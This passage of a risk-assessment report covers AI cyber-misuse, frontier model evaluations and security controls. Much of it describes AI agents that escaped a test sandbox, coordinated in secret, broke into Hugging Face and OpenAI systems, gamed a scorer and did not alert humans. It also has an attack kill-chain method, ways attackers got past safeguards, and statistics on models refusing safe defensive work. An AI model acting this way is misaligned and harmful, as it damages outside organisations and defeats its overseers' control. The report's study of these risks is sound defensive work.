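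Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find a trigger that the developer doesn't know about. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities. Trying them all at a million per second would take about four years, and the trigger could instead be a date, a topic or a style of writing. A clean result on the usual tests is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

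An assessor therefore has to rely more on records of where each data set came from and who changed it, which can rule out some forms of tampering that testing would miss. These records are most valuable for the small data sets used late in training, where most of the people with access are the developer's own staff and contractors.

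## Malicious use of the model for cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure

Even if a developer protects its model from theft and sabotage, customers could still use it to attack other people. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists "cyber offence" as one of its four main risks. This covers models that enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can enable people with little skill to carry out attacks that used to need an expert. It can also help skilled attackers do more damage, for instance by finding software flaws faster or letting one team attack many targets at once.

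Assessors have to examine both effects because a safeguard against one may not work against the other. Filters can easily spot a novice asking a model to break into a company, but an expert can split the work into questions that look harmless and spread them over several accounts.

Small operators of water, energy and health services may be the most exposed. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, argues that skilled attackers have often ignored such targets because they were not worth the effort, and that automation will probably change this. Suppose an attack on a small water company has a 5 per cent chance of bringing in a $100,000 ransom, or $5,000 on average. A skilled team whose time costs $20,000 would not attempt it, but a gang that could automate the attack for $500 would, and would also attack hundreds of similar companies.

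### From attacker to harm

Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how developers can trace the way from a model's abilities to real damage. For an attack on a hospital, an assessor might work through these steps:

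1. Choose an attacker and describe its skills, money and tools. Here it is a criminal group that uses ready-made hacking tools, rarely writes its own, and wants a ransom.
2. Choose a target and its weaknesses. The hospital's office computers are up to date, but some older equipment no longer gets security updates.
3. Break the attack into stages, which security specialists call a "kill chain". The group has to study the network, get in, gain administrator rights, reach the patient records and lock them.
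4. Find the bottleneck, the stage at which most such groups fail, and ask whether the model would get this one past it.
5. Estimate the harm. Staff lose access to records, cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere. The number of hospitals that the group could attack at once matters as much as the damage to each.

The bottleneck in an attack deserves the most attention. Suppose the group needs 4 days to study the hospital, 6 to get in and 30 to reach the records. A model that makes the first stage ten times faster saves 3.6 days, whereas one that halves the last stage saves 15 and may determine whether the group succeeds.

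The bottleneck also determines which tests are useful. If the group usually fails inside the network, the developer learns little about the risk from a quiz on security facts and needs to test whether the model can move from machine to machine. The developer can then aim its refusals and monitoring at that stage. Assessors have to update the scenarios as attackers find new uses for models.

Company frameworks mostly consider attackers with little skill. The Forum found that they generally don't cover highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may gain less from a model but could do the greatest harm with it. It also did not settle how to count small gains for many novices, who together might overwhelm defenders. A developer should therefore write separate scenarios for a novice, a skilled team and many minor attacks at once.

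### Isolated tasks, simulated networks and human trials

The cheapest tests give a model one self-contained problem, such as finding a flaw in a program and using it to retrieve hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has used 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on the expert level in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI says no model could complete a task at that level before April 2025.

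AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can do reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. But AISI's test suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved almost all of them, so it could hardly measure further progress.

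High scores on isolated tasks can be misleading. The solutions to some public challenges may have been in the training data, and developers give their models different tools, which makes results hard to compare. A real attack also requires dozens of steps on several machines, and a model that can do each step alone may still lose track of the overall attack.

Evaluators build simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can plan and complete an entire attack. These tests help show what a model can do by itself, but they show little about how much it would help a person carry out an attack.

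To measure how much a model lowers the barriers to cyberattacks, researchers run controlled trials in which some participants have the model and others have only search engines or older tools. This is the most direct measure, but the trials are slow and their results go out of date quickly. The RAND participants gained no significant benefit from AI, but they used older systems than those with which Sperisen and colleagues found a marked change for novices.

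The Forum describes developers testing a model at three points: before adding safeguards, after adding them, and shortly before release. The first results apply to a stolen copy of the model, and the later ones apply to the model as ordinary customers use it.

### Results on simulated networks

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first scouting to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a plant. The newest range, "Zero Energy", has much stronger defences.

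| Range | Model | Attempts that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

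In April 2026, the first version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts. AISI initially reported two completions for GPT-5.5 and later three. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The gap between three and six completions could therefore be due to chance.

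The Zero Energy results, published on 1 December 2026, are harder to attribute to luck. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers planted no route into the network for the models to find. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with three separately administered zones, a dedicated administrator workstation and automated protection on its computers. The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the research zone, and they received no hints on how to do so. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

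GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run. The range took five months to design, build and secure.

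Models that anyone can download are slightly behind closed models on cyber tests. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If a gap of 4 to 7 months applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, a downloadable model would match it between January and April 2027.

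That date is far from certain, because AISI cautioned that the comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps. In joint British and American testing, another open model, Kimi K3, performed well below the newest closed models at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and on The Last Ones, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

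### Whether test scores overstate the harm

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in several ways. Nobody was monitoring the network, so the models could act conspicuously and make mistakes without a security team cutting them off. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

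The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance.

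Whether the scores overstate the harm therefore depends on the target. The objection is strong for a bank whose security staff watch the network day and night, but much weaker for a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff on duty at weekends, which may be easier to break into than Zero Energy was. An assessor who applies the same discount to all test scores would probably overestimate the danger to the bank and underestimate the danger to the hospital.

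The difficulty of an attack also depends on the kind of damage intended. An attacker can bring a hospital to a standstill by disabling its ordinary office computers. To black out a power grid, an attacker usually has to understand the grid's equipment and get past safety devices that work independently of the office network. Zero Energy did not test these abilities. Cooling Tower comes closer, but three completions on one undefended simulation are weak evidence about real plants, whose equipment varies widely.

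### Company thresholds

Developers set thresholds in advance so that they do not have to decide under commercial pressure which test results are alarming. The Forum listed its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026.

| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Amazon | helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them |
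| Anthropic | significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | takes over a well-protected corporate network by itself, exploits critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them, or enables widespread fraud |
| Microsoft | *High:* helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks. *Critical:* helps a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or an expert team defeat hardened targets by new methods |
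| OpenAI | *High:* removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

When a model crosses a threshold, developers generally require more tests and stronger safeguards, and they may restrict development or release. For example, OpenAI's Critical level calls for safeguards during development as well as before release, while Google DeepMind's threshold comes with a recommended security level for the model's weights. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the Forum used for its entry.

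These thresholds are less precise than they look, because companies have not agreed on how much help is "significant" or which protections make a target "hardened". Two developers could therefore reach opposite but defensible conclusions from the same test result, which makes it hard for a regulator to show that either company broke its own rules.

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. It said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). AISI's later results fit the designation, since Astra worked out new attacks on a hardened network when given only a general goal. The results do not show that it could do the same in "many" real critical systems, which is the definition's other criterion,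 but a model needs to meet only one of the two.

Crossing the Critical threshold did not stop Astra from going on sale, because OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient. Most of the risk to the public then depends on how well those safeguards work.

### Misuse on record

Attackers were using commercial models in real operations well before Astra. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described an attack on about 30 organisations using its Claude Code coding agent. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group responsible. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded.

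Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers had posed as a security firm running authorised tests and divided the attack into innocent-looking tasks. The model made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic's estimate rests on its own records, which outsiders cannot check. Even so, the case illustrates the second effect in the Code's definition, because the group was already skilled and the model let it attack more targets with fewer people.

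On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to automate break-ins. It was made for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals and spies have used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, energy, health care and other sectors. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026).

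The FBI said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers targeted customers of a cloud backup service and went on to target more than 2,250 other organisations. The Vanguard USA reports that the attackers gained access to these organisations' systems, while Legal 500 mentions only attempted sign-ins.

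The warning coincided with a series of outages at US banks, airports and online services, but officials have not linked any of them to ARTEX (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*). An assessor should be equally careful not to count an incident as AI misuse just because its timing is suggestive.

ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to many. Attackers mostly chose cheap models from the DeepSeek Flash family, which the FBI said had no observable safeguards when a user described the work as penetration testing. A developer of a closed model could reasonably argue that its product adds little to the danger of simple attacks, since attackers already have models that work. This argument is much less convincing for hardened targets such as Zero Energy, which the two Astra models compromised but the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

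ARTEX's original developer withdrew its code on 8 October, but copies keep circulating. A company that publishes a model's weights faces the same problem on a larger scale, because it cannot recall copies or see how people use them. It therefore has to finish assessing misuse before publication.

### Stolen access to AI services

Attackers can use somebody else's AI model instead of opening an account with a developer or downloading a model themselves. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described a hacking agent that searches the internet for unprotected AI services and uses them to run its attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. Symantec had set up a decoy AI service, and the agent's operators sent their full instructions to it.

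The attackers instructed the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software to mine cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A decoy recorded more than 127,000 outside requests, though most came from people looking for AI services or trying stolen access keys. Symantec found nothing new in the individual techniques, but thought combining them in one agent reduced the skill an attacker needs.

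The owner of a hijacked service pays the bill and may also lose the account if the model belongs to a commercial provider. Amazon observed an operation whose agents stole keys to AI services and used them to obtain, at the owners' expense, the computing power to search for more keys.

The theft of customers' access keys weakens two safeguards that developers often rely on, account closure and identity checks. Closing the account harms the customer whose key was stolen, while the attacker loses only that key. Identity checks fail because the developer checked the customer, not the thief. The most valuable keys belong to security companies that have passed a strict check and can use a model's full hacking abilities. Developers should tie such access to particular devices or networks where possible, and watch for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model. The risk assessment should list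 customers' keys as assets, even though the developer does not hold them.

### What defenders lose when models refuse

Restrictions on using models for hacking also affect the people who protect computer systems. Defenders use models to find flaws before attackers do, write and test fixes, and pick out the serious alerts among thousands. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, and the company switched to models it could run itself.

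That study measured how well ten models distinguish safe requests from risky ones. Saebo and colleagues asked each model to do three things with each of 430 programs and systems that had security flaws: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate that it is real, and write a working attack. Three security experts graded each demonstration by how much work it would leave for an attacker. The researchers counted requests for explanations and for the less useful demonstrations as safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

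None of the models did well at both refusing risky requests and accepting safe ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models refused almost nothing and completed 59 to 64 per cent of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 refused the less dangerous demonstrations more often than the more dangerous ones.

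The over-refusal figures combine two different problems. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430 requests to explain a flaw. Nearly all its other refusals of safe requests came from rejecting every demonstration, a crude but understandable rule for a model at the Critical level. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also rejected all demonstrations but helped with only 37.6 per cent of the safe requests, so it must have refused almost half of the requests to explain a flaw. Refusing explanations hinders defenders far more than refusing demonstrations does, and prevents less harm.

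Whether a demonstration is safe or risky is also a matter of judgement. When Saebo and colleagues compared the experts' grades in pairs, the two experts disagreed on this in nearly a fifth of cases. The study also treats every request for a working attack as risky, although penetration testers need such attacks for legitimate work, so it may understate what defenders lose.

Among the closed models in the study, 99.5 per cent of refusals came from the provider's filters or from a switch to another model, not from the model itself. Someone who stole the weights would not be subject to those filters. The study cannot show how often the models would have refused without the filters, because the filters usually acted first. A developer should therefore test this separately before claiming that refusal training would slow a thief down.

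Letting users explain their purpose does not solve the problem of telling safe requests from risky ones. When users said they were doing a lab assignment, Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused far fewer risky ones. Anyone can lie about their purpose, as the spies reported by Anthropic did.

Developers have instead begun to give verified defenders wider access, through programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. This should work well for large software companies, whose repairs protect everyone who uses their products. But the Forum warns that applicants can fake credentials and that small organisations may be unable to meet the requirements. As a result, the water companies and hospitals that most need help could get access last.

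Restricting a model's hacking abilities is therefore most useful for giving defenders time. If downloadable models catch up within 4 to 7 months, defenders have about that long to find and repair the flaws that the restricted model can exploit. The delay helps little if only a few companies have access, or if small operators never install the repairs. A developer that relies on restricted access should state in its assessment who will use the model for defence during those months, how the repairs will reach small operators, and what it will do when downloadable models catch up.

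## AI agents that enter systems without permission

A model can also attack a computer system without being asked to. In 2026, AI agents broke into several companies' systems during tests that should have kept them contained. An assessment therefore has to consider that the developer's own models might attack the developer or outsiders.

The Code of Practice partly covers this risk. Its insider threats include AI models, and Appendix 4.4 of the Safety and Security chapter covers the possibility that a model might sabotage the developer's work or copy its own weights to a place the developer doesn't control, which the Code calls self-exfiltration. Unlike human insiders, agents can work in the tens of thousands at once, and copies of one model have the same skills and behave in much the same way.

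Those provisions concern the developer's own security. If an agent damages another company, the harm belongs in the scenarios for cyber offence and loss of control. Assessors therefore need entries in both places.

### What OpenAI was testing

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a target program and retrieve hidden data as proof. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the tests ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full abilities.

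Most of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 5 per cent used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. For the study, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

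The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do much of the reading. They warn that the model made errors and may have described the agents too favorably. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their counts are therefore best read as careful estimates.

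### Two months of warnings

Agents had been looking for ways onto the internet since the spring. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to reach online files it needed but could not open, using a shared service that supplies software packages to OpenAI's research systems. The attempt failed, but other agents succeeded by 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access. Agents had also started leaving notes for one another in the package service.

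On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. By then agents had administrator rights over the package service. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down, and engineers investigating the outage found the intrusion. OpenAI replaced the service, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

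OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not see the significance of the message board at the time. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI restarted the tests with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. By 8 July, some had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents escaped containment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They then used exposed login credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face.

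If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent of them used the message board. But a developer that runs so many agents can have a serious incident even if almost all of them stay within bounds. If each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out by itself, the probability that at least one of 20,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Once that agent posts the route on a message board, the others can use it without having to find it themselves.

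Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server units that process data sets for Hugging Face's live service. They obtained passwords and keys, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. They gained administrator control over several groups of machines less than 13 hours after reaching the first of these units. One agent altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live service.

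The agents also used other people's systems to reach their target. They stored files in a customer's account at a company OpenAI does not name, and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

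### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and made the intrusion public three days later. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose it was, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

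OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack because agents were also breaking into its systems. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of machines in its research cloud. They also obtained access tokens linked to the service that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, and created connections that may have exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. At least some of these agents used a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra.

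A monitoring tool raised an alert that day. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its systems. OpenAI stopped the tests and published a first account on 21 July. Responders had connected the agents to Hugging Face nine days after the first break-in there and 55 days after agents first reached the internet.

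OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. It removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, rebuilt the affected machines, and locked away the research model's weights. On 25 July it ended all training and use of that model and any models derived from it.

### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the agents had tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI found that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents also took part more often as their tasks became harder and as OpenAI gave them more time.

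Within hours of setting up the board, agents had a shortcut to the correct answers. They expected the test's automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way, so they did not just submit them. About 700 agents attacked a company, largely to get around this expected check. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that about 60 per cent were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 per cent for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, keeping all solutions off the internet would have removed only part of the agents'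 incentive.

More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board when the attack began took part in it, although they often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. METR found one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. It found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. A developer should not count on some of its agents to report the others.

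OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, which rewards models for completing tasks. For example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The grading system rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. Researchers call this "reward hacking". In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

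### Other incidents

Hugging Face was one of several victims. Anthropic's agents also broke into other organisations during tests in 2026, and OpenAI's models were involved in two cases during outside evaluations. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests its models. Irregular had meant to keep the exercise off the internet, but a configuration error connected it. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, which the model attacked. OpenAI's account also covers an attack during testing at AISI. Giving a dangerous test to a specialist therefore moves the risk of an escape to another organisation but does not remove it.

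An agent can also do damage without breaking in. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the site's edit history and published their findings in September. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Such a case may involve very little money, but an assessor who records only successful break-ins would miss both the case and the evidence that agents were again using someone else's system to communicate.

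### Tests with the safeguards switched off

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the plain set-up used for research models with the customer set-up, which includes instructions to stay within bounds. OpenAI reports that in early experiments, the customer set-up could cut the rate of these attacks by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the July runs it examined.

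These results suggest that the behaviour seen in July is not a direct guide to how agents would behave for ordinary customers. If agents in the plain set-up attacked outside systems in 10 per cent of runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.1 per cent. But OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so the safeguards may work less well against behaviour that has not yet been seen. The customer set-up also gives no protection when developers leave it out, as they often do during research, or after someone steals the model.

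Many tests of this kind use simulated targets, which lets evaluators observe an attack without harming anyone. However, a model may recognise the simulation and treat the attack as part of a game, so the result could overstate what it would do to a real company. A model that attacks freely whenever it believes it is in a simulation could also attack a real system by mistake. In the Irregular case, OpenAI's model apparently took a real website for part of the exercise.

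That kind of confusion does not explain the attack on Hugging Face. In the transcripts METR checked for this, it found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

### Misconfigured tests or a tendency in the models

Some experts see the July incident as mainly a human failure. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that talk of an AI acting on its own takes some of the pressure off OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Much of the later evidence supports him. OpenAI gave agents tasks that may have been impossible, let thousands of them share one vulnerable service, and restarted the tests three days after it collapsed. These are ordinary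 engineering mistakes that a company can correct without learning anything new about AI.

Others emphasise how much the models did without direction, and OpenAI has moved towards this view. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developer did not want, to solve hard tasks. Similar behaviour had appeared in separate training runs since May and in more than one model, including one already on sale. Cools also said that the system had followed specific instructions, but METR found that the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one target.

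Faults in the test made it possible for an agent to get out, and training affected whether it would try. A less capable or less persistent model might have run in the same faulty sandbox for months without incident, and the research model might have done no harm in a well-built one. The company is responsible in either case because it chose both the training and the test.

An assessor should therefore reject a plan that addresses only one of the causes. If OpenAI only repaired its package service, the next model could look for another flaw, as agents did within two days of the repairs in July. If it only improved training, one agent among tens of thousands could still lapse and reach the internet. The evidence about training is also weaker, because it comes mostly from OpenAI's own review, and the causes in training were outside METR's remit. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent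 investigators to examine those causes in future cases and check whether the planned remedies address them, which it acknowledges could take weeks or months.

### What to ask before a test begins

An assessor should first establish what the agents can reach. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach the package service, which did. A list of permitted connections is therefore incomplete unless it also covers everything that each connected system can contact. The assessor should then suppose that one of these systems has an unknown flaw and check whether any other barrier would still separate the agents from the outside world.

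Developers can list the outside organisations that agents are most likely to target in each test. Hugging Face was a predictable target because it hosts data related to the kind of test the agents were taking, and in May an agent had already searched its site for a missing file. Developers can also check that the fictional names in an exercise do not belong to anyone, which would have taken Irregular minutes. Outside organisations gain nothing from the test and have not agreed to the risk, so a developer has less right to accept it on their behalf than to accept a risk to its own servers.

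Monitoring helps only if the person who receives an alert can tell that something is wrong. This is difficult in a hacking test, where evaluators expect to see break-ins. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the June alert to ExploitGym and took no action to stop the run. Before a test starts, its designers should list the actions it is meant to involve, so that a responder can recognise any others. OpenAI has since extended automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, although it made this judgement with hindsight.

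The assessment should also name the people who can stop a test and record how long stopping it takes. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the June decision to let the run continue by default. Shutting everything down is harder than pausing one test. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family, but later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A developer can test its own shutdown process with a timed drill.

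Finally, someone has to know whom to tell about an intrusion. A victim that quickly learns which agents attacked it and how can look for damage in the right places, whereas Hugging Face spent a week investigating an unknown attacker. The public and legislators may learn of an intrusion much later. Fortune (2026) reports that after the July incident, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. The wiki episode became public only when outsiders found it.

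The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it received the report. Article 55 of the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". Fortune attributes deadlines of 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, to the Article, but they come from the Code, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether the Act covers a break-in during an internal test is still in dispute, but a developer can't wait for lawyers to settle that while its agents are inside another company's network. It should agree before the test on who will contact the victim, who will contact the authorities, and who can approve both messages if an attack begins at a weekend, as the Saturday attack on Hugging Face did.

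## Security controls and the evidence that they work

A developer needs controls that make intrusions rare and a way to find out whether those controls work. In Appendix 4 of the Safety and Security chapter, Samwald and colleagues set 25 security objectives and list measures for reaching each one. Four groups of objectives cover the company network, the stored weights, the software that uses the weights, and insiders. The last group covers assurance, meaning checks on whether the other protections work.

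A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the change in its Model Report. For example, the listed measure for encryption keys is to store them in a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip inside a computer, but a developer could use a separate tamper-resistant device. This flexibility spares developers from buying equipment that doesn't suit them, but it makes evidence more important, because judging whether a substitute works equally well takes an official much longer than checking that a listed measure is in place.

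### The company network

The general measures, which any careful company would take, are meant to stop intruders who use stolen passwords, deceptive emails, infected USB sticks or known software flaws. Staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password, and they don't share accounts. The office network uses a standard called 802.1X to check each device's identity before carrying its traffic, so a visitor can't get access just by plugging in a laptop.

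The list also includes "zero trust". Older company networks checked people at the edge and trusted anyone inside. In a zero-trust network, each system checks the user and the device at every request, so an attacker who takes over a recruiter's account can reach only what the recruiter could. This helps much less if permissions are too broad, as the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's Slack showed.

Email filters and software updates work mainly on known attacks, so they offer little protection against a new flaw. How well rules on removable media work depends on what staff think they cover. Few people would apply them to a charging cable, which can carry an attack as a USB stick can.

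### Weights in storage, in transit and in use

Protecting model weights starts with a register of every device and location that holds a copy. A register doesn't prevent theft, but the developer needs it to know which machines to protect and which copies to delete when the model is retired. Because an engineer might make an extra copy for a test and forget to record it, the developer should also search its storage for files that match the weights and compare the results with the register.

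Developers also control who can use the machines that store weights, and set up alerts for copying to "unmanaged" devices, such as personal laptops. An alert helps only if someone reacts in time, and an attacker can copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

Encryption scrambles the weights so that they are useless without a key. The listed standard is 256-bit security, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so a thief would look for the key rather than guess it. Developers decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Someone who steals a hard drive or taps a cable gets nothing usable, but an attacker with access to a running machine might get the decrypted weights, because the chips need them to compute an answer.

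Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. It relies on a "trusted execution environment", an isolated part of a computer that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a calculation needs it. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protects the data even if an attacker has compromised the operating system. The hardware also produces a signed record of the code it is running, a process called attestation. The developer can set its key store to release the key only if that record matches approved code. A cloud company's technician could then maintain the server without being able to read the weights.

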